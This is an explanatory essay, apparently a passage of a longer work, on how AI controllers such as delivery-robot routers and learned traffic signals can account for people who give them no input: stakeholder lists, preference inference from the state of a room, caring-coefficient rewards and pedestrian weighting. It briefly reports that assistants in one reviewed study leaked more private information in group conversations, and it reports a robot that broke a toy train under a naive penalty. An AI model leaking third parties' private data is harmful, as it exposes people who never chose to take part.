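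The worry about including too many people applies almost entirely to votes, because unaffected people who vote can change the outcome, as the coin-tossers did. Counting the interests of someone who is unaffected adds zero to the total and wastes only the time it took to list them. It therefore makes sense to be generous about whose interests a controller counts, even if one wants to be strict about who votes on its design.

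### Looking for stakeholders

Value sensitive design, which Friedman and others developed, separates direct stakeholders, who interact with a system, from indirect ones, who don't. The indirect group can be enormous, and Ajmani and colleagues report a criticism that its breadth may lead designers to neglect marginalised people. A designer who lists "pedestrians" includes wheelchair users but may never consider them specifically.

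Ajmani and colleagues interviewed three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers. They call these people secondary stakeholders, meaning people who influence AI systems without having a direct contract with one. Some of them supplied plenty of input but had no say in what happened to it, which makes them almost the reverse of an affected party without input. One volunteer moderator knew that language models were being trained on her platform's content, but she could refuse only by leaving the community. A former data annotator began to wonder what her work was for only when she had to tag photographs of border crossings. A designer therefore shouldn't take a large amount of data from someone as a sign that they have been heard.

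The interviews also show that large groups of people are hard to reach. One researcher who trained models on public datasets wrote articles for people whose data might have been included, but she found the effort hollow because she couldn't tell whether those people read the articles. Another researcher had more success with a small group. He was building tools for farmers who feared that AI would disrupt how they worked, and he brought in agricultural extension workers to mediate.

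AI assistants raise the listing problem in a different form, because they usually have one obvious user. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed research on how assistants built on large language models come to involve other people. They screened 3,470 records, ended up with 58 studies, and found five pathways:

- Several people use the same assistant, for example through a shared account.
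- One person's assistant writes to, negotiates with or otherwise deals with someone else.
- Separate users depend on the same hidden machinery. In one case, two people ran an application in separate sessions that shared a temporary data store, which didn't distinguish between them.
- The user's emails, calendar or documents contain information about other people.
- Microphones and cameras pick up people nearby, such as a passer-by whose voice the assistant mistakes for its user's.

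The last two pathways involve people who may never know that the assistant exists. They account for 23 of the 123 cases in which the review recorded somebody's involvement, or under a fifth. That share reflects what researchers chose to study and doesn't show how often each kind of involvement happens. It also depends on how direct involvement is defined. Chen and colleagues count the recipient of an assistant's message as directly involved, even if that person never replies and so gives the assistant no input. The pathways are more useful than the percentages because a designer can go through them one at a time and ask who each one might affect.

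Some developers also tell their models how to treat third parties. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. The constitution says Claude should follow the instructions of its "principals", who are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on the model, and users. It also asks Claude to keep caring about the well-being of other people in a conversation. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. For conflicts between a user's wishes and the well-being of outsiders, the constitution compares Claude to a building contractor, who gives clients what they want but follows the safety codes that protect everyone else.

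Third parties' interests count under Anthropic's constitution, largely as a limit on what the model will do for its principals, but third parties can't give the model instructions. The constitution describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave, so its actual behaviour needs separate testing. One study in Chen and colleagues' review found that models leaked more private information in group conversations than in comparable one-to-one conversations.

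### Overlooked or unwelcome

A complete list is useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on it. *Algorithms in the room*, a 2025 article by Mills and Sætra about decisions on sustainable development, distinguishes groups that are "omitted, but not opposed" from groups that are "opposed, whether omitted or not".

Groups of the first kind are left out because decision-makers have limited time and attention, and tend to consider what comes to mind easily. For example, a politician in a rich city can easily picture streets full of petrol cars, and so sees electric cars as the solution without thinking of the people who live near the mines that supply minerals for the batteries. The politician has nothing against these people, and might well change the plan on hearing about them.

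Opposed groups are those the decision-maker knowingly leaves out, or would still leave out after learning about them. The decision-maker needn't be malicious. Including the group may cost too much, conflict with their goals, or require them to admit that an earlier decision was wrong. Mills and Sætra give the example of closing city streets to cars, which often meets opposition because cities have already spent so much on roads.

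Information helps overlooked groups because they were excluded for lack of it. It does little for opposed groups, who were excluded for a different reason. It can even make matters worse for them if it lets a decision-maker appear to have consulted them. Mills and Sætra see the same danger in using generative AI to simulate these groups' views. They borrow an image from the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who describes developing countries as having won a seat at the table but with their microphone switched off.

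It may be hard to tell from outside whether a decision-maker overlooked a group or left it out deliberately, because "we didn't think of them" is a convenient excuse. One fairly easy test is to tell the decision-maker about the group, propose a specific change that would help it, and see what happens. If a city has heard for years that its signals make pedestrians wait too long, another study of pedestrian delay probably won't help. Opposed groups need protection that doesn't depend on the decision-maker's goodwill, such as a legal limit, a vote, or a representative who can block the decision.

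### A list for a fleet of delivery robots

Suppose a company wants to run delivery robots on a town's pavements. A controller will choose their routes and speeds to keep delivery times short. The company could draw up its list in four steps.

1. Write down everything the robots use up, give off or replace, and who else that touches. They take up pavement and crossing time, make noise, record video and do work that couriers used to do.
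2. Look for silent people. Ask who is present but undetected, who is outside the system, who will arrive later, and who can't express themselves. Then ask whose information the robots collect along the way.
3. Split any group whose members would fare very differently. A pedestrian can step off the kerb to get past a robot, but a wheelchair user may have to turn back.
4. For each group, note roughly how many people are in it, the worst that could plausibly happen to them, what the controller receives from them, and who would prefer to leave them off.

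| Group | Main effect on them | What the controller receives |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Faster or slower deliveries | Orders and ratings |
| People walking | Short delays | An obstacle on the sensors |
| Wheelchair users | Blocked pavements | An obstacle on the sensors |
| Blind pedestrians | Collisions and falls | An obstacle on the sensors |
| Residents beside the depot | Noise at night | Nothing |
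| People on the video | Loss of privacy | Images they didn't choose to send |
| Couriers | Lost work | Nothing |

The company probably did not overlook the couriers, since replacing them may be the purpose of the fleet. Adding them to the company's own list won't help them much unless someone outside the company can hold the company to it.

The list of affected people could go on for ever, from the couriers to their landlords and beyond. A reasonable rule is to stop when a full pass through the steps adds nobody whose interests could change a decision, even assuming the highest plausible number of such people and the largest plausible loss to each.

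Suppose the controller can use either of two routes to a housing estate. The short one saves 30 seconds on each of 200 deliveries a day, or 100 minutes in total. But it follows a narrow pavement, where 300 people on foot would lose 10 seconds each, or 50 minutes in total. If these were the only effects, the short route would be better. But six wheelchair users would also have to turn back and lose 10 minutes each, which raises the losses to 110 minutes and makes the long route better. A controller that left out those six people would choose the wrong route.

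Someone then remembers the dog walkers on the long route. There are at most 20, each losing at most 10 seconds, so together they lose a little over 3 minutes. That is less than the 10-minute gap, so the company can leave them out. It should keep a running total of such omissions, because four groups like this would together be enough to reverse the decision. The company is also counting a minute of a customer's time as equal to a minute of a wheelchair user's, a choice it would have to defend separately.

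The rule needs an exception for serious harm. Blind pedestrians should stay on the list however few of them there are, because including a handful of people might barely change a total measured in minutes. A constraint, such as a low speed limit near people, protects them. The company should also reopen the list when somebody who isn't on it complains, or when the controller gains new options, such as faster robots or another route.

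## Estimating the interests of people who cannot be asked

The delivery company now has a list of the people its robots affect. To choose a route, it also needs numbers, such as how much a wheelchair user loses when a robot blocks the pavement. It should ask the people it can reach, but someone has to estimate the interests of the rest, usually in one of four ways.

| Method | What it assumes | Error it invites |
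|---|---|---|
| Ask similar people | They have the same needs | Missing needs they don't share |
| Read past behaviour | People did roughly what they wanted | Mistaking a lack of choice for a lack of interest |
| Use a standard value | One figure fits everyone it covers | Undercounting the poor and the unusually vulnerable |
| Protect people's options | More options leave people better off | Protecting options nobody needs |

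### Asking people like them

A town planning a street for the residents of 2050 might ask the people who live there now as stand-ins. Some AI agents use themselves as the stand-in. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019), an agent estimates another agent's reward by working out what reward it would get if the two swapped places.

An agent that estimates others' interests by imagining itself in their place can miss how they differ from it. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) shows this in a simulated kitchen that one agent uses after another. Cooking with peanuts contaminates the kitchen, which takes one step to clean or two to disinfect. An agent that planned as if it would be the next cook only cleaned, because it had no allergy. The next cook was allergic and couldn't cook at all. In another test, a tall agent put the salt on the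 top shelf, where a shorter one took longer to get it. Agents that planned for the actual next cook avoided both problems and took at most one extra step.

The controller should therefore ask people who are similar in the respect that matters. For example, a stranger with a peanut allergy is a better guide to what a cook with that allergy needs than a housemate of the same age and income who has no allergy.

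Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, tested an agent in a gridworld based on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns points only for reaching a goal quickly, but it can get stuck in a vat itself, and it uses that experience to judge the situation of someone else who is stuck. An agent that couldn't get stuck would lack this experience. In a layout where a rescue required a detour, an agent trained on the points alone never rescued anyone, while an agent trained with added terms for empathy and for avoiding damage made the rescue in 99.8% of episodes.

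### Inferring preferences from an intact vase

People's actions leave evidence of what they want, even when nobody watches them act. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents a method based on this idea. In its main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in its path. The robot has never seen Alice move, but it can see that the vase is intact even though she has been walking around the room. It infers that she has probably been avoiding the vase because she wants it unbroken.

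1. It starts with a list of features that might matter, such as the number of broken vases, standing on a carpet and being at each door. A reward function gives each feature a weight, and θ stands for the whole set of weights.
2. For any θ, it works out how Alice would probably have behaved. The method assumes that she chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q measures the total reward she can expect after taking it. She therefore acts almost at random when little is at stake and nearly always chooses well when a lot is.
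3. It considers every path that Alice could have taken and adds up the probabilities of those that end with the room as it is now, a state called s₀:

   p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(path | θ), summed over all paths ending in s₀.

4. It looks for the θ that makes s₀ most probable, after allowing for a prior belief about the weights. This θ has a negative weight on broken vases.
5. It adds these weights to the ones in its instructions, multiplied by a number that sets how much the instructions count. The best plan is then to walk round the vase.

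The more trips Alice makes across the room without breaking the vase, the stronger the evidence that she cares about it. Suppose she has four equally short routes, one of them through the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase and picks a route at random, it will survive one trip with probability 3/4, so one trip is weak evidence. It will survive ten trips with probability about 0.06. If she cares and always avoids the vase, it will certainly survive, so an intact vase after ten trips is about 18 times as likely if she cares as if she doesn't.

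A simpler approach is to penalise the robot for changing anything. Shah and colleagues tried this in a room with a moving toy train, and the robot immediately broke the train to keep it in one place. With their own method, the robot left the train alone, because no particular position of the train helped explain what Alice had done.

The method failed when the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken. Its survival was then no evidence that she cared about it, so the robot gave the vase almost no weight and walked through it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it considered more routes, including some that passed the vase, and so avoided it. This limitation matters for people who give a controller no input, because the things they care about may never have been in the way of the people whose behaviour shaped the place.

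The original method also needs a hand-written list of features and a complete model of how the world works. It has to consider every possible past, which is feasible only in small gridworlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaces that step with learned models that simulate human actions backwards in time. From a single snapshot, its algorithm could reproduce a specific skill in a physics simulator.

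Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, had 72 people arrange objects in pantries, fridges and other storage online, then tested whether models for household robots could put further objects where each person would. Models that used both the person's past arrangements and the objects already in place did better than models that used only one. But such data reflects the person who does the arranging and leaves out others in the household, such as a child who can't reach the shelf.

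### When the existing state reflects neglect

The inference from the vase works because Alice could have broken it and didn't. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) shows that the state of an environment can be treated as if a human had chosen it from all possible states. But a high kerb at the end of a street isn't evidence of what wheelchair users want, because they didn't choose it.

Suppose that kerb has had no ramp for 20 years. A robot assumes that each year the council would build a ramp with probability 20% if people wanted one and 2% if they didn't. The chance of 20 years without a ramp is then about 1% if people want one and 67% if they don't. The robot concludes that the missing ramp is 58 times as likely if nobody wants one. But if the council never listened to wheelchair users, the yearly probability was 2% whatever they wanted, and the missing ramp is no evidence of what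 they want. The calculation is the same as for the vase, but the robot is wrong about who could change the street, and each further year of neglect makes it more confident in the wrong answer.

Shah and colleagues' experiments include a mild version of this. A robot that finds two apples in a basket infers that Alice wants apples and harvests more. But if it assumes she had 100 time steps to collect them, it infers she didn't care much, since she could have picked many more. A robot that didn't know the orchard had been locked would also underestimate how much she wanted apples. The inferred reward also usually favours keeping things as they are, so a robot that learned from a neglected street would tend to leave it neglected.

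Shah and colleagues suggest that future versions could model an environment as the work of several people with different goals. In the kerb example, the model would also need to include how much power each person had.

### Few people crossing

Even when an observer can watch people directly, their behaviour may be a poor guide to their interests, for instance because they may not yet know how to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops the usual assumption that people act almost optimally from the start. It considers a person who improves over time, in that either their average results catch up with those of the best fixed strategy or their choices settle into the pattern in step 2 above. It proves guarantees for some methods of inferring such a person's preferences, and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

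Time helps people who are still learning, but not people who have no good option. If 20 people a day cross a busy road, perhaps only 20 want to, or 200 want to and most find it too dangerous. Planners call the missing crossings suppressed demand.

Suppose 200 people would each value crossing the road at between 0 and 10 minutes of their time, with the values spread evenly across that range. The wait and the danger together are as bad as losing 9 minutes, so only the 20 people who value crossing at more than that will cross. A new signal would reduce the 9 minutes to 2. An engineer who counts only the present users will estimate that the signal saves 20 × 7 = 140 minutes a day. But another 140 people would start to cross, gaining an average of 3.5 minutes each, or 490 minutes in total. The full benefit is therefore 630 minutes a day, and the engineer has missed more than three-quarters of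 it.

To estimate how many people would cross a dangerous road if it were safer, an engineer could count people on a safer road with similar homes and shops on both sides, or install a temporary crossing and see who uses it. Counting for longer on the dangerous road won't reveal this.

### Standard values and who can pay

Public agencies often use standard monetary values for things like an hour of travel time or an hour without power. These values are convenient and cover people who never answer a survey. They often come from what people pay, or say they would pay, to avoid a loss. But willingness to pay depends on how much money someone has as well as on how much the loss would hurt.

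Suppose a power cut would hurt every household equally, and each would pay 0.1% of its yearly income to avoid it. A household with an income of £100,000 would pay £100, and one with £20,000 would pay £20. A controller has to cut off either a street of 100 of the richer households or a street of 400 of the poorer ones. The richer street would pay £10,000 in total to avoid the cut, and the poorer street would pay £8,000. If the controller measures harm by willingness to pay, it will cut off the poorer street, even though that hurts four times as many households just as badly.

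In general, what someone would pay is roughly

harm to the person ÷ value of an extra pound to the person.

If an extra pound is worth five times as much to the poorer household, adding up willingness to pay gives its suffering one fifth of the weight of the richer household's. Dividing each amount by income corrects for this in this example, because the result is 0.1% for every household. Using one average figure for everybody also corrects for it.

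An average also hides people for whom the loss is unusually bad. In a power cut, a household that depends on a ventilator would get the same figure as one that only has to reset its clocks. The figure comes from people who can answer surveys and pay bills, so a newborn's interest in a warm room counts only as far as its parents include it in their answers. The harm from an hour without power also depends on how long the power has been off, since the eighth hour of a winter power cut is worse than the first.

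### Protecting options

A designer who can't work out what people want can try to preserve those people's options. Alamdari and colleagues tested this with a locked mail room and a single key. After collecting its own package, an agent could leave the key in a nearby room open to two of the five other agents, in a second room open to four, or in a distant common area open to all. The agent carried the key further as it gave more weight to the others' ability to collect a package, choosing the nearby room at a weight of 1, the second room at 5 and the common area at 25.

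The agent didn't need information about why anyone wanted a package. But the designers had already decided to protect people's ability to collect packages, and they knew who could enter which room.

Empowerment, the measure of control in the gridworld experiments, doesn't need a list of options, but it does require knowing what each person can do. Yang and colleagues warn that knowing this may be unrealistic with several bystanders.

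Still, an assistant that pursues its estimate of one person's goal can be worse for everybody else than one that protects that person's options. With assistants that could freeze the bystander, Yang and colleagues found a disempowerment rate of 27% when the assistant maximised the user's empowerment and 96% when it pursued the user's inferred goal, their lowest and highest rates. They suspect the goal-pursuing assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the way.

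### Adding other people's prospects to the reward

*Be Considerate* also proposes a way for a learning agent to use estimates of other people's interests. The agent does its task first, and others then use the same place. At each step before the last, its reward is α₁r₁, where r₁ is the reward for its own task. If a step ends the task and leaves the world in state s′, the reward is

α₁r₁ + γα₂ Σ P(V) V(s′).

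V(s′) is an estimate of the total future reward that someone else can expect from s′ onward. There can be several estimates, for different people or for one person whose goals are uncertain, and P(V) is the probability given to each. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count slightly less. The "caring coefficients" weight the agent's own reward (α₁) and everyone else's prospects (α₂).

An earlier version of the paper, *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), has an example with convenient numbers. Two agents each need the same key to build a box, and each loses a point per step. They act at the same time, so the first agent gets a weighted share of the second's reward throughout instead of an estimate at the end. The first agent can do three things:

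| First agent's choice | Its own reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leave with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Return the key on the way out | −25 | −33 |
| Let the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, the first agent leaves with the key. If α₂ is raised to 0.5, leaving with the key scores −85.5, returning it scores −41.5, and waiting scores −45.5, so the agent returns the key. The agent loses 1 point by returning it and saves the other agent 90, so any α₂ above 1/90 is enough to make it do so. If α₂ is above 1, the first agent waits its turn.

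Giving one person a high weight can harm another. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) retells a second example, in which Alice loses 20 points whenever someone walks through her garden. An agent that gives her a weight of 1 walks round it. With a weight of 10, the agent also spends 50 points on a fence to keep Bob out, and Bob has to take the longer path. The paper suggests giving larger weights to people who are worse off, but someone still has to choose how much larger.

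The formula can also give the agent a reason never to finish its task, because the penalty for the mess it leaves applies only when the task ends. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the agent will still finish if every step carries a penalty, future rewards are not discounted, and the task can always be completed.

A bigger difficulty is that the agent acts on estimates of other people's interests, which a designer still has to get by one of the four routes above. In most of the experiments, the agent had exact information about the others' prospects. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that inaccurate estimates could make the agent harmful, and that different people's rewards may be on different scales.

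### When the estimates disagree

These methods will often give different estimates for the same group. Alamdari and colleagues compared three ways of handling this in an example where six agents want to play with a doll in turn. An agent that averaged over the others' prospects left the doll near most of them. One that considered only the worst prospect put it where the longest walk was as short as possible. A third, which counted losses relative to the start but ignored gains, left the doll where it was, because moving it would have hurt one agent.

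The worst-case rule is the most protective of the three, but it lets any estimate with a probability above zero determine the decision, however far-fetched. A designer can use a less extreme rule and still be cautious.

1. **Set a range.** Suppose the delivery company isn't sure how many wheelchair users would use the narrow pavement on its short route each day. It has counted two, but others may avoid the street because it is narrow. A count on a wider street nearby suggests there could be as many as 12.
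2. **Check whether the decision changes within the range.** The short route saves customers 100 minutes a day, costs other pedestrians 50 and costs each wheelchair user 10. The two routes are equally good with five wheelchair users, so the decision does depend on the number. If the range had been 6 to 12, the company could have chosen the long route without counting any further.
3. **If it does, find out more or choose the smaller mistake.** A few weeks of counting on a temporarily widened pavement might settle the question. If the company has to decide now, it should compare the worst that could follow from each choice. With 12 wheelchair users, the short route would be worse by 70 minutes a day. With two, the long route would be worse by 30. The company should take the long route and look again once it knows more.

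As before, a risk of serious injury calls for a constraint instead. The answer also depends heavily on the ends of the range. If the company could argue the upper figure down from 12 to 7, the same rule would favour the short route, so someone other than the company should set that figure.

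## Counting pedestrians and residents in traffic control

The delivery company can take a few weeks to count wheelchair users, but a traffic signal has to decide every few seconds who goes next, so it depends on what its sensors detect at that moment.

### What each sensor misses

Many signals detect vehicles with loops, coils of wire under the road that respond when metal passes over them. A loop can count vehicles but not the people in them. Cameras can count pedestrians as well as vehicles, but they can miss people standing behind others. Cities also buy journey times from companies such as INRIX, which collects them mainly from vehicles with GPS. These GPS traces cover whole trips, including roads without sensors, but provide little information about people on foot.

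| Source | What it registers | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Loop in the road | Vehicles | Pedestrians, passengers and some cyclists |
| Camera | People and vehicles in view | Anyone hidden or out of view |
| Push button | The first request to cross | Later arrivals, and people who don't press |
| GPS traces | Vehicles and phones that share their position | Most pedestrians, and drivers who share nothing |
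| Wi-Fi logs | Phones and laptops that connect | People without a device, and sometimes visitors |

None of these sources measures what the traffic does to a family living beside the junction.

*Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (Poudel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses Wi-Fi logs to estimate where people walk on a university campus in Charlotte, North Carolina. The network recorded 88,409 devices in a month. The researchers wanted to describe typical campus travel, so they removed devices that appeared on fewer than three days, which made up 11.81% of the data. This is sensible for their purpose, but it excludes short-term visitors, who are the least likely to know where the crossings are.

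Levinson (2026), in *Measuring Pedestrian Delay in Sydney from Signal Data*, found a correction factor of about 2.2 for Sydney's button records, and a separate set of video recordings gave almost the same factor. Levinson then applied the method to 174 junctions and estimated about 332,000 crossings in one day. If everyone waited for the signal, the total wait was 3,700 hours, or 40 seconds per crossing.

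Many pedestrians cross before the signal changes. In the video recordings, this cut total pedestrian delay from 12.9 hours to 8.5. A city that measured only the time people actually spend waiting at the kerb would therefore count each early crossing as an improvement.

### A reward that counts only vehicles

Much recent research on traffic signals uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions in a simulation and gradually favours those that earn more reward. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, trained such a controller for a simulated crossroads. At each decision, it receives the number of vehicles in every lane and the time that the current green has lasted. It then picks one of eight pairs of traffic movements that can safely go together. Its reward is

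r = −Σ (d / 300),

where d is a vehicle's delay in seconds and the sum covers every vehicle approaching the junction. A pedestrian's wait changes neither the information the controller receives nor its reward.

On a traffic pattern it had trained on, the controller cut average delay by between 11% and 32%, depending on the movement, compared with a well-tuned conventional signal. That signal lengthens or shortens its green lights as vehicles arrive, so it is harder to beat than the fixed timings many studies use.

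On one unfamiliar traffic pattern, however, two left turns with only 60 vehicles an hour had slightly longer delays than under the conventional signal. Kwesiga and colleagues suggest this happened because the reward depends on total delay, to which those turns contribute very little. The objective gave every vehicle equal weight, so a small group can end up worse off even when the controller counts it in full.

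To make this controller fair to pedestrians, a city would have to retrain it with pedestrians in the simulation and their waits in the formula, because the controller learns its behaviour before it is installed. In *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*, Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026) reviewed 44 recent papers on learned control of several junctions at once and found only two whose reward included pedestrians.

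### Twelve cars and twenty pedestrians

Suppose 12 cars carrying an average of 1.3 people each are waiting for a green light, and 20 pedestrians are waiting to cross in front of them. Whichever group goes second will wait another 20 seconds.

| What the controller counts | Cars | Pedestrians | Who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 12 | 0 | Cars |
| People | 15.6 | 20 | Pedestrians |
| People, but with only a button to detect pedestrians | 15.6 | 1 | Cars |

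Counting people instead of vehicles reverses the decision, but only if the controller can detect how many people there are. With only a button, it can't distinguish the 20 pedestrians from one. The city could compensate by giving each press a weight of 16, but then a single pedestrian would also hold up all 12 cars.

Counting people can also favour vehicles. If a bus carrying 40 people joined the queue, the count would be 55.6 people in vehicles to 20 pedestrians.

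A city that wants to protect pedestrians has three main options: give each person a weight, limit how long anyone waits, or change what the signal does when it receives no input.

### A weight for each person

Zhang and colleagues built a controller for three junctions on Elgin Street in Melbourne, again in simulation. Its reward at each step is

r = −(w₁ × people in delayed vehicles + w₂ × pedestrians waiting).

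A vehicle counts as delayed while its speed is below 5 km/h. Both weights are 1, so a bus passenger, a driver and a pedestrian count equally. Someone who waits longer is counted at more steps, so a long wait counts for more than a short one.

In the rush-hour simulation, average delays were as follows.

| Controller | Seconds per vehicle | Seconds per pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed signals, each junction timed separately | 311 | 304 |
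| Fixed signals, timed to give cars a run of greens | 258 | 309 |
| CMRM, another learned controller | 238 | 57 |
| Zhang and colleagues' controller | 134 | 72 |

The improvement over fixed signals is very large, partly because the fixed signals are a weak baseline. The formulas that set their timings use only vehicle volumes, and pedestrians wait five minutes on average, more than seven times the Sydney estimate.

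The comparison with CMRM is more informative. In all six simulated scenarios that included pedestrians, at least one other controller made pedestrians wait less than Zhang and colleagues' controller did, but usually delayed people in vehicles much more. They think their controller favoured vehicles because far more people were travelling in them than walking. When each person's delay is weighted equally, helping the larger group is often the easiest way to reduce the total.

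A controller that gets better at reducing total delay can make pedestrians wait longer. Zhang and colleagues' design splits each decision into smaller parts to help the controller learn. This splitting reduced total delay substantially in all three scenarios they tested, but it lengthened pedestrians' waits in all three. In the rush hour, the average number of pedestrians waiting at any moment rose from 61 to 74.

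A city can respond by giving pedestrians a higher weight. Levinson (2026), in *Whose Time Do Traffic Signals Save?*, estimated how much higher it would need to be in Sydney. The study modelled signals at 95 junctions that aim to let people cross within 30 seconds of the first button press. The change would save pedestrians about 440 hours and cost vehicles about 886. At 1.2 people per vehicle, the cost is 1,063 hours of people's time, so the change is worthwhile overall only if an hour of waiting on foot counts for more than

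1,063 / 440 = 2.42

times an hour of waiting in a vehicle. A seven-day version of the experiment at 35 junctions gave 2.22.

With a weight of 2.42, seven pedestrians would be enough to go ahead of the 12 cars. With equal weights, it would take 16.

Levinson points out that pedestrians wait in the fumes of a busy road with some risk of being hit, while people in cars wait in air-conditioned comfort. Pedestrians also wait longer, about 40 seconds per crossing compared with 10 per vehicle. These are good reasons for a weight above one, but they don't determine whether 2.42 is too high. The city has to choose the number, and drivers will reasonably want to know how it did so.

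Some of the benefit doesn't depend on this choice. At 29 of the 95 junctions, the model reduced delay for both groups, because letting pedestrians go sooner can also bring forward the next green for some vehicles. A city could start with those 29 junctions.

The calculation assumes that everybody waits for the signal. Pedestrians who already cross early would gain less, so the true break-even weight may be higher. The calculation also holds the numbers of pedestrians and vehicles constant. It therefore omits suppressed demand, the people who would start to cross if the wait were shorter, and including them would tend to lower the break-even weight. It also omits drivers who would take a side street to avoid the extra delay.

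### A limit on waiting

A lone pedestrian with a weight of 2.42 still has to wait for the 12 cars, and may then have to wait for the next 12. A limit on waiting time protects this person however many people are in the competing traffic. It also suits the equipment cities already have, because it requires only the time of the first arrival, which is roughly what a button records, while a weight per person requires a count of everyone waiting.

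Two studies of the Charlotte campus trained controllers with a softer version of this idea. The street is 750 metres long, with one main junction and seven crossings between junctions. In the 2025 study, Poudel and colleagues gave the controller a penalty of the form

exp(k × number waiting × longest wait),

where k is a constant that sets the scale. Pedestrians and vehicles have separate penalties, and the controller tries to keep the sum low. Because of the exponential, the penalty grows faster and faster as a queue gets longer or older.

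With twice the usual number of pedestrians and vehicles, the average waits were as follows.

| Control of the crossings | Seconds per pedestrian | Seconds per vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed signals | 6.0 | 42.6 |
| No signals, drivers give way | 2.2 | 25.9 |
| Learned controller | 2.0 | 20.5 |

The first row makes the learned controller look much better than the second does, but the second is closer to the real street, where those seven crossings have no signals. At the usual level of demand, the learned controller only matched having no signals, with average waits of 2.1 seconds on foot and about 21 seconds in a vehicle under both. The case for signals there would have to rest on safety, since the simulation without them produced an average of 28 conflicts over right of way at two and a half times the usual demand.

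The campus also has an unusually high share of pedestrians, with 2,223 an hour to 202 vehicles, or 11 to 1. At the Sydney junctions, about 14 vehicles pass for every pedestrian who crosses. A controller that serves pedestrians well on the campus might not do so where they are a small minority.

Poudel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DeCoR*, compared the exponential penalty with one that multiplies the number waiting by the longest wait. The exponential penalty reduced the longest pedestrian wait by 17.8% and the longest vehicle wait by 31.8%. Total waiting also fell, so the longest waits weren't shortened by making everyone else wait longer.

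This penalty still doesn't guarantee that anyone will cross within a set time. One person who has waited two minutes gives a product of 1 × 120 = 120, while 20 people who have waited ten seconds each give 20 × 10 = 200. The controller would be penalized more for delaying the 20, even though the one person has waited 12 times as long. A constraint that requires the controller to let people cross within, say, 60 seconds of the first press would protect that person regardless of the queue.

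*DeCoR* also used a second learned program to place the crossings. The program replaced the seven crossings between junctions with four, and the average time to reach one fell from about 90 seconds to 73. Its reward depended on average time and the number of crossings, so it could remove a crossing that a few people relied on if the others gained enough. In the existing layout, three of the seven crossings each served only 2% to 5% of pedestrians. Some of those people may now have further to walk, and the average doesn't reflect how much harder an extra 100 metres is for someone who walks slowly or uses a wheelchair.

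On the new layout, the signal controller reduced waits to 1.3 seconds for pedestrians and 9.9 for vehicles, compared with 6.0 and 28.4 under fixed signals. But it had perfect information about where everyone was. Poudel and colleagues acknowledge that real sensors are noisy and can miss people, that the simulated pedestrians never crossed against the signal, and that they tested only one street. They also didn't model injuries. A real controller would need to work when a camera fails, and the person it doesn't detect might have waited longest.

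### Green by default in London

Transport for London's trial took the third approach. At 18 stand-alone crossings, pedestrians had a green light until a sensor detected an approaching vehicle. The signals followed fixed rules and didn't learn.

The trial report, *Green Person Authority*, describes two sets of vehicle sensors. One set is some distance up the road, so that the signal can often change before a vehicle has to stop. The other is at the stop line, where it can detect vehicles the first set misses and keep the light green for a stream of traffic. When a vehicle triggers a sensor, pedestrians get a countdown and time to clear the road before the light turns green for traffic. In heavy traffic, the crossing works much like an ordinary one.

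Engineers in London had first tried the idea on two bus-only roads, and then at nine sites in 2018. Pedestrians got more green time, but the evidence about how people behaved was inconclusive, and four of the nine sites went back to normal. The 18 crossings in the main trial switched over in May and June 2021. Engineers chose them partly because they were near places such as schools, shops and stations, and partly because their equipment was suitable.

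| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Green time for pedestrians | 56 extra minutes per 12-hour day, on average |
| Time saved by all pedestrians at an average crossing | 1.3 hours a day |
| Pedestrians obeying the signal | Up 13% on average |
| Bus journey times | Largest increase 9 seconds |
| General traffic journey times | Largest increase 11 seconds |
| Cycle journey times | Not calculated |

Extra green time helps only if someone is there to use it, so the 1.3 hours is the better measure of the benefit. If 500 people used a crossing each day, they would save about nine seconds each. That is a modest gain, but the change seems to have delayed drivers very little. Across all the sites, general traffic was 0.1 seconds faster on average, and about half the sites had small improvements. Transport for London sensibly attributed differences this small to normal fluctuations.

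Compliance with signals improved in 47 of the 57 periods that observers surveyed and got worse in six. TfL (2022) told the public that this reduced the risk of a collision, which is plausible, but the surveys recorded people and vehicles disobeying signals, not collisions. Part of the improvement may also have happened without anyone becoming more patient. If the signal is green for more of the day, more people will arrive on green and fewer will have a red light to disobey.

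The trial also compared each crossing only with its own past, while traffic was recovering from COVID restrictions. Comparing them with a few similar crossings that kept their old signals would have helped to separate the effect of the new default from other changes in 2021.

Crossings with fewer than 7,000 vehicles between 7am and 7pm gained 60 to 120 minutes of pedestrian green. Busier crossings typically gained 10 to 35 minutes, because a vehicle was nearly always approaching. The new default therefore helped least on the roads that are hardest to cross without a signal. Transport for London decided to concentrate on quieter roads, which makes sense if the aim is to get the most from a limited budget, but people who live along busy roads will need one of the other remedies.

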